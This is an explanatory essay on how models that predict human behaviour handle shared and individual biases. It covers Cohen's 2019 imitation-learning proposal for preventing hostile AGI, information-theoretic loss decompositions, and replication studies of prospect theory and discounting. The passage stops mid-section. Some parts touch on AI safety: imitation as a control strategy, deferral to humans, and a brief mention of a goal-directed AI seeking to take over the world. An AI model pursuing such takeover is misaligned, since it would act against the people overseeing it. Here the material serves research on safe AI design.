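# Shared and Idiosyncratic Human Biases in Models That Predict Human Behaviour

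## What is the disagreement about, and what do its terms mean?

A model of human behaviour gives probabilities for what people will do next. Economists fit such models to purchases, and psychologists fit them to choices in experiments. A large language model starts out as one too, since it learns by predicting text that people wrote. People repeatedly depart from rational choice, often in ways that an observer can foresee, so anyone who builds such a model has to decide how to handle these departures. Nearly everyone shares some of them, such as the pull of an immediate reward. Others are peculiar to one person. For example, a driver may go out of her way to avoid a certain road. It is not obvious which of these departures a model must reproduce to predict or imitate people well, or how much accuracy it loses by leaving either kind out.

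### The 2019 exchange

The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen raised the matter in 2019 in *Just Imitate Humans?*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI risk. He proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and audio files, and recording what they type. A program would use the recordings to learn a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its operators would then run many copies of that policy, much faster than a person thinks. Cohen hoped that enough copies, doing human-level work such as monitoring computers and writing code, could stop anyone from building an artificial general intelligence (AGI) hostile to people. He was fairly sure that seven billion copies would be enough, and thought it plausible that a thousand would.

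In the comments, Cohen worked out a version in which the humans remain available. At each step the program estimates how much it would learn from seeing what the humans do. If the estimate is above a threshold, the humans choose the action and the program updates its model of them. Otherwise, the program draws an action at random from the probabilities in its current model. Cohen also suggested pooling the records of many households and marking each observation with a household's number, so that the program could learn from all of them and still act like household 2 when its operators asked it to. He and two co-authors later proved error bounds for an imitator of this general kind in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). Their results cover a world in which the learner cannot undo a mistake by starting again.

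Cohen's most persistent critic in the thread was apparently Wei Dai. (The critic mentions having written a post on "counterfactual oracles", question-answering AIs that learn only from occasions when nobody reads their answers, and Dai (2019), *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, covers that subject.) Dai compared the imitator with a goal-directed AI, such as a reinforcement learner, which picks actions to maximise a reward. A goal-directed AI needs only a rough model of people where the details don't affect its goal, but an imitator has to match whatever the people did. Dai objected that the imitator would therefore use computing power on error tendencies that stem from quirks of human physiology and psychology, or on the way a particular picture stirs an old memory and influences an unrelated decision. Dai saw no good way to focus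 the imitator on the parts of a person that matter, such as values and strategic reasoning. If there is none, someone might well build a dangerous goal-directed AI before anyone has a usable imitator.

Cohen's reply takes up only a few sentences, but it contains four separate claims:

1. At a given level of inaccuracy, the error that remains in the imitator is more likely to concern quirks than matters important to the task, because the task and the human way of going about it determine most of what a person does.
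2. Errors about quirks are safe to ignore.
3. Some biases are common to all people and impossible to miss when watching someone do a routine task. Any system that has to predict people must model these, including a goal-directed AI trying to take over the world.
4. Models of these shared biases will fall out naturally from modelling human planning as taking the obvious shortcuts that save time and space (that is, memory).

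He granted that Dai's worry about wasted effort probably had something to it, though he thought the effect small.

Cohen offered these claims as expectations, without data, and they need different kinds of evidence. Measuring the remaining error would show whether it mostly concerns quirks. Whether such errors are harmless depends on what the imitator is doing, because a system that is wrong about almost nothing except quirks could still do serious damage by getting one of them wrong. The claim about shortcuts is a psychological hypothesis that could be false even if everything else Cohen said were true. His reply also doesn't clearly cover some cases. Most people may share a bias that appears only in rare situations, such as a building fire, so watching them do routine tasks would never reveal it. A quirk can also directly affect the task, as when a manager never reads past the first page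 of a report.

In 2019 a model that imitates people was mostly a thought experiment, but such models are now part of widely used AI systems. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learners that their developers keep close to a purely predictive "base policy".

### The terms

Suppose Ruth drives to the same office every weekday. She can take the bridge, which is quicker, or the ring road.

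Ruth's *preferences* are what she wants from the trip, such as arriving early rather than late. Her *policy* is the rule that describes what she does: on a dry weekday she takes the ring road with probability 0.9 and the bridge with probability 0.1, and in snow she always takes the ring road. The policy doesn't include her reasons, so it would be the same whether she hated the bridge or forgot it existed on nine mornings out of ten.

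*Decision noise* is the variation in one person's choices when the same situation repeats. On two mornings with the same weather, traffic and departure time, Ruth may take the ring road one day and the bridge the other.

A *bias* is a repeatable departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard of rationality. Suppose that Ruth allows twenty minutes every morning for a drive that takes thirty, and is surprised each time. She always errs in the same direction, so anyone who knows about her error can predict it. The AI researcher Rohin Shah contrasted bias with noise in an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast. Shah said that someone who models people as making only random errors has to treat a mistake a person makes every time as a coin that happens to land tails on every toss. Filan added that, in practice, such a model would lead one to infer that the person wanted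 the mistaken action all along.

A *predictor* is a model that outputs probabilities for what a person will do next. Ruth's husband is a predictor when he says there is a 90% chance that she will take the ring road. An *imitator* is a predictor whose predictions someone samples and carries out as actions. An example is a chauffeur who picks a route at random each dry morning, with a 90% chance of the ring road and a 10% chance of the bridge. This chauffeur would match Ruth's choice on only 82% of dry mornings (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while one who always took the ring road would match it on 90%. But only the sampling chauffeur would take each route about as often as Ruth does.

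*Log loss*, the usual score for a predictor, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, Ruth's husband scores −ln 0.9 = 0.11 on a morning when she takes the ring road and −ln 0.1 = 2.30 when she takes the bridge. Lower is better, so a confident forecast that turns out wrong scores badly. If his probabilities are exactly right, his loss averages 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.33. No forecaster can average less without information that he lacks, because the remaining loss is due to decision noise. A neighbour who knows nothing and gives each route a probability of 0.5 averages 0.69.

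Training an imitator means reducing this number. In 2025 Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, described how to do this with a neural network. The trainer gives the network a situation from the historical record, then adjusts its parameters so that it gives more probability to the action the person took. In the 2019 thread Cohen had described the same aim as minimising the KL divergence from the human policy to the imitator's, which is the extra average log loss from predicting with the imitator's probabilities instead of the human's. He did not define "inaccuracy" in his first claim, but this divergence is a natural reading of it.

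### Why a bias needs a standard

Ruth usually takes the ring road to work, although another road is quicker. If she only wants to get there quickly and knows which road is quicker, her choice is biased. But if she dislikes driving high above water and would gladly give up five minutes to avoid it, the ring road is the better choice for her. Her policy is the same in both cases, so to call it biased, one has to say what she is trying to achieve and what a rational person would do to achieve it.

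Filan pressed Shah on an extreme form of this. Someone who pursues one goal perfectly behaves exactly like someone who pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible. Shah agreed that the two cannot be distinguished by behaviour alone, and he had met this problem in his own experiments. In a 2019 paper, he and his co-authors split a simulated person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planning module", which contains the person's biases and uses the reward function and the person's surroundings to produce a policy. When they trained a neural network to find both parts at once, using only agreement with the behaviour as the criterion, the resulting pairs produced the right behaviour, but neither part was meaningful on its own. An agent that then pursued the learned rewards earned about zero on average, as would be expected if it had pursued a randomly chosen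 reward.

To get further, they had to assume something about the person. In one version, they assumed the person plans nearly optimally, so they started the planning module as an optimal planner and let it change only as much as the behaviour required. In the other, they assumed they already knew what the person wanted in half of the tasks, so they could learn the person's biases from those tasks and use them to infer the person's goals in the rest.

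This matters for reading Cohen's claims because inferring what Ruth wants (the problem of *reward inference*) requires taking a view on her biases, while predicting her route requires only her policy. Someone can get that policy exactly right without deciding whether she is mistaken.

### Two shared biases and a quirk

The example of a bias that Shah gave Filan was hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in how people value things that they will get later. Offered one chocolate in 30 days or two in 31 days, a person chooses to wait for the two. Thirty days later the same person, with one chocolate on offer now and two tomorrow, takes the one. A simple formula reproduces the switch:

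value = amount / (1 + k × days)

Here k measures impatience. The table uses k = 1.5. For comparison, it also shows the values for someone who discounts *exponentially*, which means multiplying the value by the same factor (here 0.9) for each day of delay.

| Option | Hyperbolic, k = 1.5 | Exponential, 0.9 per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One chocolate today | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Two tomorrow | 0.8 | 1.8 |
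| One in 30 days | 0.022 | 0.042 |
| Two in 31 days | 0.042 | 0.076 |

The hyperbolic discounter prefers one chocolate in the near pair and two in the distant pair. With k at 1.5, the preference switches when the first chocolate is eight hours away. The exponential discounter prefers two both times. A much more impatient exponential discounter, with a factor of 0.4, would take the single chocolate both times. Exponential discounters never switch because each extra day of waiting reduces the value by the same proportion. The standard of rationality here is consistency, which means that a plan should not change merely because time has passed. Impatience alone, even a strong desire for chocolate today, does not violate this standard.

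The switch is an obstacle for anyone who predicts choices by assuming that people discount exponentially. They can set the daily discount factor to match today's choice or next month's, but no single factor fits both.

From here on, a *shared bias* is one that most people show in the same direction in the same kind of situation, though its size can differ from person to person. In the example, someone with k at 0.5 values two chocolates tomorrow at 1.33, waits for them, and never switches on this particular offer, even though the curve has the same form.

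Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes several shared biases in risky choices. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

A *quirk* is a repeatable bias peculiar to one person or a few. Suppose Ruth skidded on the bridge one winter and has mostly taken the ring road since. She says that the bridge is perfectly safe and that she only cares about getting to work on time, so by her own standard she is making a mistake when she avoids the bridge on nine dry mornings out of ten. The records of a thousand other drivers contain no trace of this habit, so a predictor trained on them would expect her to take the bridge, but a few weeks of her own trips would correct the forecast. By contrast, a predictor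 can learn the general shape of the hyperbolic discounting curve from strangers and apply it to Ruth the first time someone offers her a chocolate. Cohen's numbered households allow both kinds of learning, since the program can learn what the households have in common from the pooled record and use each household's number to learn what sets it apart.

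## How much accuracy does a predictor lose by leaving out a bias?

On dry mornings, Ruth's neighbour averages a log loss of 0.693 with an even forecast, and her husband averages 0.325 with the true probabilities. The difference, 0.368, is the KL divergence from Ruth's policy to the neighbour's forecast, or what the neighbour loses by being wrong about her. For a person who takes each action a with probability p(a), and a predictor that gives it probability q(a), the formula is

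KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) × ln[p(a) / q(a)]

where the sum runs over the available actions. The logarithm is the amount by which the predictor's loss exceeds a perfect forecaster's when the person takes action a. Multiplying by p(a) and adding up gives the average.

The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) use this in their textbook *Information Theory* to prove that the true probabilities are the only forecast that minimizes average log loss. A predictor therefore can't improve its average score by treating people as more sensible than they are. The divergence is infinite if the predictor gives zero probability to something the person sometimes does, so a model in which people never make mistakes has infinite loss the first time somebody makes one.

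These figures are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms give bits, and one bit is 0.693 nats. Bits also measure storage. Polyanskiy and Wu show that a compression code designed for the wrong probabilities needs extra space, on average, equal to the KL divergence in bits, to within one bit for rounding. This lets us compare the accuracy that a rule about people adds with the space needed to write the rule down.

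### Splitting the loss in two

Suppose a predictor makes the same forecast q for everyone in some situation. Person i has policy pᵢ, and p̄ is the average of all their policies. For any action,

ln[pᵢ / q] = ln[pᵢ / p̄] + ln[p̄ / q]

Multiply both sides by pᵢ, add over the actions and average over the people. The last logarithm is the same for everyone, so averaging replaces the pᵢ in front of it with p̄. The result is

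mean of KL(pᵢ‖q) = KL(p̄‖q) + mean of KL(pᵢ‖p̄)

Polyanskiy and Wu call a version of this the golden formula. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) calls it the compensation identity and uses a form that holds on any measurable space, so the action can be continuous, such as a driving speed. It also holds when some people are given more weight than others.

The first term on the right is the loss from being wrong about the average person, which includes any loss from leaving out a bias that most people share. The second term is the loss from making the same forecast for everyone. It doesn't contain q, so changing that forecast can't reduce it, and a predictor with no information about the individual does best by forecasting p̄. The second term also equals the mutual information between person and action, which is how much, on average, knowing who is choosing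 helps to predict the choice.

Now take a group of drivers for whom route A is the better road. The predictor expects them to choose well apart from some random errors, so it gives route A a probability of 0.8. In fact half of them take it with probability 0.7 and half with probability 0.5, for an average of 0.6. The shared term is

0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.2) = 0.105

For the individual term, the divergence from the average is 0.022 for drivers at 0.7 and 0.020 for drivers at 0.5, which gives a mean of 0.021. A second group has the same predictor, but its drivers are at 0.95 and 0.65.

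| | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers' probabilities of taking A | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.95 and 0.65 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Forecast | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shared term (nats) | 0.105 | 0 |
| Individual term (nats) | 0.021 | 0.077 |
| Total (nats) | 0.126 | 0.077 |

In the first group, getting the average right would remove five-sixths of the avoidable loss. In the second, the predictor already has the average right, so all of the avoidable loss comes from differences between drivers. Both results are mathematically possible, so only measurements of real choices can show whether shared or idiosyncratic biases matter more.

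The two terms don't correspond exactly to shared biases and quirks. The individual term also includes differences in taste and circumstance, such as one driver's liking for the view from the bridge. A shared bias that varies in strength contributes to both terms. In the first group, everyone takes route A less often than predicted, some by 0.1 and others by 0.3. The average shortfall goes into the shared term, and the spread around it goes into the individual term.

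With two routes to choose from, the individual term cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats, however much people differ. (For two equally common types of source, *Comparing cosmic web classifiers using information theory* (2016), a cosmology paper that uses the same quantity, gives the equivalent range of 0 to 1 bit.) The shared term has no upper limit, and a predictor that gave route A a probability of 0.999 would lose 2.09 nats on the first group from that term alone. So a predictor that is overconfident about how rational people are can do much worse than one that only ignores individual differences.

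The percentage of correct guesses would not show any of this. In the first group, a predictor that gives route A a probability of 0.8 and one that gives it 0.6 would both guess route A every time, and both would be right 60% of the time. A predictor that used each driver's exact probability would also be right 60% of the time (70% for one half and 50% for the other). A study that reports only this percentage may therefore show no benefit from modelling a bias even when the bias is large.

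This identity is closely related to the bias-variance decomposition in statistics. For squared error, the average squared distance from a set of numbers to a guess equals the squared distance from their mean to the guess, plus their variance. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025) extends this result to a family of error measures that includes squared error, and *Bias-variance decompositions* (2025) explains that KL divergence belongs to the same family. But "bias" in that literature means a learning algorithm's tendency to favour certain solutions when data are scarce, and the variance is usually across predictors trained on different data, not across people. Variation across predictors calls for a different average than variation across people. For log loss, *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2021)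 averages the logarithms of the predictors' probabilities and rescales the result. By that method, two predictors that give route A probabilities of 0.95 and 0.65 average 0.856, while the ordinary mean for two drivers with those probabilities is 0.8.

### Rare and common situations

The figures above are losses per occasion. A predictor's overall loss is the sum of both terms across all situations, weighted by how often each situation arises. If the first group's situation makes up 1% of all decisions, its shared term adds 0.001 nats to the average loss per decision. If the second group's situation makes up 20%, its individual term adds 0.015 nats, about fifteen times as much.

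Rarity can make even a very large error almost invisible. Suppose a predictor is badly wrong about how people behave in a building fire, at a cost of 2 nats each time, and that one decision in 100,000 takes place in a fire. The error adds 0.00002 nats to the average. (Log loss also takes no account of what is at stake in a fire.)

### When is a bias worth learning?

A learner with limited data can't adopt every pattern it notices, because some are accidents. The minimum description length principle, or MDL, offers a test. Imagine writing down a record of people's choices as briefly as possible, in two parts. The first part describes a model, and the second gives the choices in a code based on the model's probabilities. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) writes the total length as

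L(θ) − log Q(choices)

where L(θ) is the number of bits needed to describe the model's parameters θ. The other term is the model's total log loss in bits. A new rule about people makes the first part longer and the second shorter, so it is worth adding only if it saves more bits than it costs. If the rule takes L bits to describe, applies to a fraction f of decisions and saves s bits each time it applies, it pays off once the number of decisions exceeds

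L / (f × s)

A rule that corrects the shared error in the first group of drivers saves 0.105 nats, or 0.151 bits, each time it applies. If the rule takes 200 bits to describe (about 25 typed characters) and applies to 1% of decisions, it will have saved as many bits as its description takes after 200 / (0.01 × 0.151), or about 132,000 decisions. A thousand people would reach that total by making 132 decisions each.

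A 200-bit rule about one person might also apply to 1% of decisions but save only 0.030 bits each time, the size of the individual term in the same example. It would need about 660,000 decisions, all from that person, which would take 18 years to collect at a hundred a day. The individual rule needs 5,000 times as many decisions per person as the shared bias. A factor of five comes from its smaller effect, and the remaining factor of a thousand comes from having nobody else to learn it from.

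A predictor can get most of the benefit of modelling a shared bias even if it gets the bias's size noticeably wrong, so a crude rule can be more worthwhile than an exact one that takes longer to describe. *Relative Entropy under Ordered Chi-Squared Constraints* (2026) shows that a forecast which gives weight λ to the true distribution, and the rest to a wrong one, removes at least the fraction λ of the avoidable loss. It often removes more. For example, moving the forecast for the first group halfway to the true value, from 0.8 to 0.7, cuts the shared term by 78%, from 0.105 nats to 0.023. If this halfway rule takes only 100 bits to describe, the reduction in loss outweighs those bits after about 84,000 decisions.

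The 200 bits are only an illustration, because a rule's length depends on the language used to write it. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* treats this as the main weakness of the two-part method, which needs some further principle for choosing the code. The problem is worse for neural networks, because their parameters have to be rounded before the bits can be counted, and the count depends on the precision chosen. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* avoids the problem with a *prequential* code, which predicts each item from the ones before it, so the parameters never have to be written down.

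The dependence on language also explains how a quirk can come to need only a short description. Describing Ruth's habit from scratch means specifying that drivers can have bad experiences, that they associate these with places, and that they then avoid those places. But a model trained on thousands of drivers may already contain all of this, because many people avoid a road after an accident. The description then only has to add Ruth's details, and if the model's data include her skid, it may need just one number for how often she avoids the bridge.

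Polyanskiy and Wu calculate how much accuracy a forecaster loses by having to learn one unknown probability from yes-or-no observations. A good method, due to Krichevsky and Trofimov, is to add a half to the count of each outcome and use the resulting proportions as the next forecast. After nine trips by the ring road and one by the bridge, it gives the ring road a probability of 9.5 / 11, or 0.86. Over n trips, this method loses at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits more than a forecaster who knew the true probability from the start. A saving of 0.030 bits on each relevant occasion offsets that loss after about 150 occasions. If 1% of decisions are relevant, that takes about 15,000 decisions instead of 660,000. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves a related result for a wider class of models, motivated by neural networks. The loss again grows with the logarithm of the amount of data,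 but the multiplier depends on the model's geometry, not only its number of parameters.

### What a Bayesian predictor can lose in total

A Bayesian predictor starts with a list of candidate policies and gives each one a prior weight. It predicts with their weighted average, and after each observation it moves weight towards the candidates that gave that observation a high probability. Suppose the true policy is on the list with prior weight w. The probability that the predictor gives to any complete record is a weighted sum over the candidates, so it is at least w times the probability that the true policy gives to that record. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

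predictor's total loss ≤ true policy's total loss + log(1 / w)

The inequality holds for every possible record of any length. If the true policy is not on the list, the inequality still holds for each policy on the list, so the predictor does nearly as well as the best of them.

Suppose the candidates for the first group of drivers are "0.7" and "0.5", each with a weight of ½. The predictor then loses at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit over a driver's whole life compared with someone who knew the driver's type. A predictor that always forecasts 0.6 loses that much in 33 trips on average, and its loss keeps growing. With a thousand equally likely people on the list, the predictor loses at most ten bits in finding out which of them it is watching. Cohen's household numbers would eliminate even that loss, because they identify the person the program should imitate.

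Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor extends this approach to all computer programs, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. If the shortest program for the true policy is 200 bits long, log₂(1 / w) is about 200 bits. The learner therefore loses roughly as many bits as it takes to write the policy down, which connects this bound to the MDL test. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that the bounds for Bayesian mixtures also hold for Solomonoff's predictor in any computable environment. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) shows that Bayesian predictions converge to the true probabilities without assuming that observations are independent or that their source is stable over time, so the people being predicted can change. However, no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor exactly, and its guarantee doesn't automatically apply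 to a trained neural network.

The bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. If the total is at most 200 bits, no more than 2,000 decisions can have an expected excess loss above 0.1 bits. Those decisions might all come in the first month, or some might come years later, such as when the building first catches fire.

Cohen's 2019 program deals with part of this problem by handing control to the humans when its expected information gain from them is high. This gain is the individual term from the identity above, with candidate policies in place of people and the program's current weights in place of equal ones. When this weighted average is below a threshold ε, the true policy's contribution to it must also be below ε. The divergence from the true policy to the program's forecast is therefore less than ε divided by the true policy's current weight, a guarantee that Cohen stated in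 the thread. If ε is 0.001 nats and the weight is 0.5, the divergence is below 0.002 nats. If the weight is 0.01, the bound rises to 0.1 nats, about as large as the shared error in the first group.

### How small errors add up

An imitator may take thousands of actions in a row. By the chain rule for KL divergence, which Polyanskiy and Wu prove, the divergence between two distributions over whole sequences is the sum of the divergences at each step. Each step's divergence is averaged over the histories that the person, not the predictor, would produce.

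If a predictor gives 0.6 to a driver whose true probability is 0.7, and never learns better, it loses 0.0216 nats on the first trip and 2.16 over a hundred. Pinsker's inequality turns these totals into a statement about behaviour. For any event at all, the probabilities that two distributions give it differ by at most

√(KL / 2)

with KL in nats. On a single trip this comes to 0.104, very close to the true difference of 0.1. For events that depend on ten trips, such as "she takes the bridge at least four times", it is 0.33. From the 93rd trip on it exceeds 1 and no longer rules anything out. Guaranteeing in this way that every probability over a run of 1,000 decisions is within 0.1 of the human one would require an average loss of no more than 0.00002 nats per decision. That happens to be what the building-fire error adds to the average. The guarantee also covers an imitator acting alone,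 provided that the world responds to its actions as it would to a person's.

*Strongly Convex Divergences* (Melbourne, 2020) sharpens Pinsker's inequality, but there is no useful version in the other direction, because a large divergence can go with a small difference in behaviour. If a person does something once in a hundred decisions and the predictor gives it a chance of one in 10²⁰, the predictor loses 0.40 nats per decision on average. That is almost four times the shared term in the first group, although the predicted probability of any event on a single occasion is off by no more than 0.01.

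### When Cohen's first claim holds

Cohen expected an imitator's remaining error to concern quirks more than matters important to the task. The arithmetic supports this if the imitator learns from records of behaviour instead of assuming that people are rational, if the records come from many people with only a little from each, and if the important behaviour comes up often. The shared part of the error then shrinks first, because everyone's record helps to correct the average, while only one person's record helps to correct each quirk. Cohen's own reason was that the task dictates most of what people do, which amounts to saying that the important behaviour is common to everyone and comes up all the time.

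The claim fails if the predictor's form prevents it from learning the average. A model whose prediction is fixed at 0.8 for the first group will lose 0.105 nats to the shared error whether it has had ten observations or a million.

It can also fail for shared biases that appear only in rare situations, and there the number of people matters. Suppose a 200-bit rule would remove the building-fire error. If the error adds 2 nats (2.9 bits) of loss per occasion and occurs once in 100,000 decisions, the rule saves more bits than it takes to describe after about 6.9 million decisions. With a thousand people that is 6,900 decisions each, so the imitator learns the fire rule before it learns a one-number quirk that needs 15,000 decisions from the person who has it. With five people it is 1.4 million each, so the imitator learns the quirk first. Cohen's original proposal, with one group of people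 in one house, is much closer to the five-person case, and his later version with many households could reach the thousand-person case. Even then, the records would have to include about seventy fires at these rates.

The identity separates what people share from what they don't, whereas Cohen's claim separates what matters to the task from what doesn't. These distinctions don't always match, because a habit that people don't share can still matter to the task. A model that imitates the manager who reads only first pages may have learned everything except that habit, and still get the manager's decisions wrong whenever the important figure is on page two.

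## Which biases are shared, and how much does knowing the person add?

The sizes of the shared and individual terms depend on how people actually choose. Much of the evidence about shared biases goes back to a small study. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky gave 20 choices, most of them between gambles, to students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States. Between 64 and 141 people answered each one. Two of the questions offered these choices:

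- a 45% chance of winning 6,000, or a 90% chance of winning 3,000
- a 0.1% chance of winning 6,000, or a 0.2% chance of winning 3,000

In both questions the smaller prize is twice as likely as the larger one. Someone who weighs each prize by its probability should therefore choose the larger prize in both or in neither. But in *The decision paradoxes motivating Prospect Theory* (Millroth, Nilsson and Juslin, 2019), only 14% chose the larger prize in the first question and 72% in the second.

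Random error alone can't produce this switch. With such tiny chances, the two options are worth almost the same, so a noisily rational person would choose nearly at random. The share choosing the larger prize would rise towards 50%, but not past it. If the true share is 72%, a predictor that forecasts 50% loses 0.10 nats per answer, about as much as the shared term in the first group of drivers.

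### The same questions in other countries

Ruggeri (2020) put 17 of the 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the currency. In the combined sample, a majority again took the safer gamble in the first question above and the long shot in the second. The questions form 13 such contrasts, and 12 of them had the same result as in 1979. But when each question is counted separately in each country, 77% of the effects were smaller than in the original study.

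Ten of the 13 contrasts replicated in every country. The other three all tested the reflection effect, in which people reverse their preference when gains become losses. The weakest of these replicated in only 16% of countries. In its gain version, people choose between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000. In 1979, 65% took the larger prize, but in 2020 people split 51 to 49, and they split the same way on the loss version. Ruggeri argues that there was no preference to reverse, which seems right. A predictor that kept the 1979 figure of 65% would lose 0.04 nats per answer on the gain version, so knowing the direction of a bias isn't enough if its size comes from an old sample.

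Replication depended more on the question than on the country. Rates ranged from 15% to 100% across individual questions and from 69% to 94% across countries.

Choices about delay show a similar pattern. Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) surveyed 13,629 people in 61 countries for *The globalizability of temporal discounting*. Participants first chose between about a tenth of the average monthly household income now and 10% more in a year (in the United States, $500 or $550). Later questions adjusted the amounts to each person's earlier answers and tested for five inconsistencies. These included present bias, the switch in the chocolate example, and gain–loss asymmetry, in which people discount future gains more than future losses.

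All five inconsistencies appeared in every country. On a scale from 0 (always patient) to 19 (always impatient), national averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. But differences between countries explained at most 20% of the variance in these scores, and only 2% to 8% of the variance in who showed a given inconsistency. Knowing someone's nationality therefore helps a little in predicting how patient they are, but almost not at all in predicting whether they are present-biased.

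Some of the national variation in patience is probably a reasonable response to inflation rather than bias. At 50% annual inflation, $550 in a year buys what $367 buys today, so it makes sense to take $500 now instead. Ruggeri and colleagues found that people in countries with extreme inflation strongly preferred early gains. They were also less likely to show most of the inconsistencies, perhaps because someone who takes the money now in every question never switches.

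Both surveys have the same limits. The choices were hypothetical, and the participants were younger and better educated than the general population.

### A bias in the average and a bias in a person

A bias can appear in 61 countries without most people in them having it. In the discounting survey, 54% of participants showed at least one inconsistency and only 2% showed four. The most common, gain–loss asymmetry, appeared in 40%. Present bias was rarer, so on this test it isn't shared by most people. The test may well miss some people who have it, because a hyperbolic discounter switches choices only on some offers, and each participant saw just a few. But a careless participant can also show an inconsistency by accident.

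The evidence for prospect theory shows the same gap between average and individual behaviour. Millroth and his co-authors had 346 Americans answer 16 problems that together tested for nine paradoxes. Nobody showed all nine, and more than half showed three or fewer. The researchers also explain that majority choices can make a paradox look more common than it is. If 60% of people choose the safe option in one question and 60% choose the risky option in its partner, as few as 20% could have switched from safe to risky, with the other 80% choosing consistently.

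Ruggeri checked for this by comparing each person's answers to the two questions in a contrast. On average, 47% of these pairs fitted prospect theory but not expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. About 44% fitted both theories, and 9% fitted neither. If each person had the same probability of choosing the riskier option in both questions and switched only by chance, switches in the two directions would be equally common. Instead, switches in the direction prospect theory predicts were about five times as common as switches in the other direction. So the bias is real, even though slightly fewer than half the participants showed it in a typical contrast.

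It may also be less evenly spread than the cross-national results suggest. Millroth and colleagues found that most of the effects prospect theory attributes to how people weigh probabilities, including the switch between the two questions above, appeared only in highly numerate people. The exception was a reluctance to buy insurance that might not pay out, which appeared at every level of numeracy. People with low numeracy seemed to follow a simpler rule and avoid the option with the greater risk of the worst outcome. Three-quarters of this sample had low numeracy, while two-thirds of Ruggeri's had been to university, which might explain why the two studies' replication results differed so much. If so, a predictor that applied prospect theory to everyone would use the wrong shared bias for a large part of the population.

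The shared term can still be large. It depends on the gap between the forecast and the average person, and a change in half the population can move that average a long way. In the pair of questions at the start of this section, missing the shift from 14% to 72% adds the same error to a prediction whether everyone's probability moved or only some people switched completely.

### How stable are one person's biases?

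Knowing a person's biases helps predict their later behaviour only if those biases last. Stango and Zinman (2020), in *Behavioral Biases are Temporally Stable*, measured 25 biases in 845 American adults in 2014 and again in 2017. Across the population, the proportion of measurements that showed bias barely changed, from 43% to 42%, and the share of people with a given bias changed by two percentage points on average.

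Individuals were less consistent. For the average bias, 73% of people got the same result, biased or unbiased, in both rounds. This figure overstates their consistency, because results often match by chance when a large majority shows the bias. If 82% of people show a bias in each round, independent results would match 70% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²).

A better measure is whether the people who were most biased in 2014 were still the most biased in 2017. The correlation between the two rounds averaged 0.33, where 1 would mean the ranking stayed the same and 0 would mean no relation. It ranged from 0.02 to 0.59 across individual biases.

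The correlation may be this low because people changed over the three years, or because a short test gives a poor reading of a stable bias. To separate these explanations, Stango and Zinman used each person's other biases to help estimate the stable part of each bias, since chance errors in different tests should mostly be unrelated. The average correlation then rose from 0.33 to about 0.80. This suggests that only about 40% of the variance in a single measurement reflects real differences between people (0.33 / 0.80 = 0.41). The rest is error, including the crudeness of the test and the person's own decision noise.

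Longer tests measure individual biases more reliably. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) reviewed 108 studies that measured biases in individuals. When researchers checked whether a test's items were consistent with one another, the consistency usually passed the conventional standard of 0.70. A 26-item test of temporal discounting reached 0.97. Tests of two well-known biases repeatedly fell below the standard: framing effects, where a change of wording changes the choice, and the sunk cost fallacy, where people persist with something because they have already put money or effort into it. Only two of the studies tested the same people twice, and the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.78. None of the studies measured individual differences in the planning fallacy, which is roughly what Ruth shows when she allows twenty minutes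 for a thirty-minute drive.

Berthet and de Gardelle also point to a tradeoff between the size of a task's average effect and how well the task tells people apart. This is consistent with the two loss terms, since a task that pushes everyone the same way by the same amount produces a large shared term and no individual term, which makes it useless for ranking people.

### How inconsistency limits any predictor

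Suppose someone answers the same yes-or-no question on two occasions, and the two answers agree 73% of the time, the average agreement in the American study. If the probability of a yes is p each time, the chance of agreement is

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.73 when p is 0.84 (or 0.16). A predictor given the exact value of p would be right 84% of the time and still average 0.44 nats of log loss, all from decision noise.

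The same 73% could also come from a mixed population. If 46% of people always repeat their answer and the other 54% toss a coin, the best predictor is right 73% of the time and has an average loss of 0.37 nats. Every other mixture that gives 73% agreement lies between these two cases. Either way, the loss from noise is several times the 0.10 nats a predictor would save by learning the shared bias about tiny probabilities.

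These are only rough figures for the noise in real decisions, because the label "biased" often summarises several answers and because some people may have changed between 2014 and 2017. If they did, part of the disagreement isn't noise, and a predictor with more recent data could do better. The figures still show why a predictor of individuals should be judged against how well a person's own answers on one day predict their answers on another, rather than against a perfect score.

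### One bias is a weak guide to another

If people who show one bias also tended to show the others, a model could estimate how irrational someone is in general from a few questions. For example, it could predict that someone who falls for the sunk cost fallacy is probably also overconfident.

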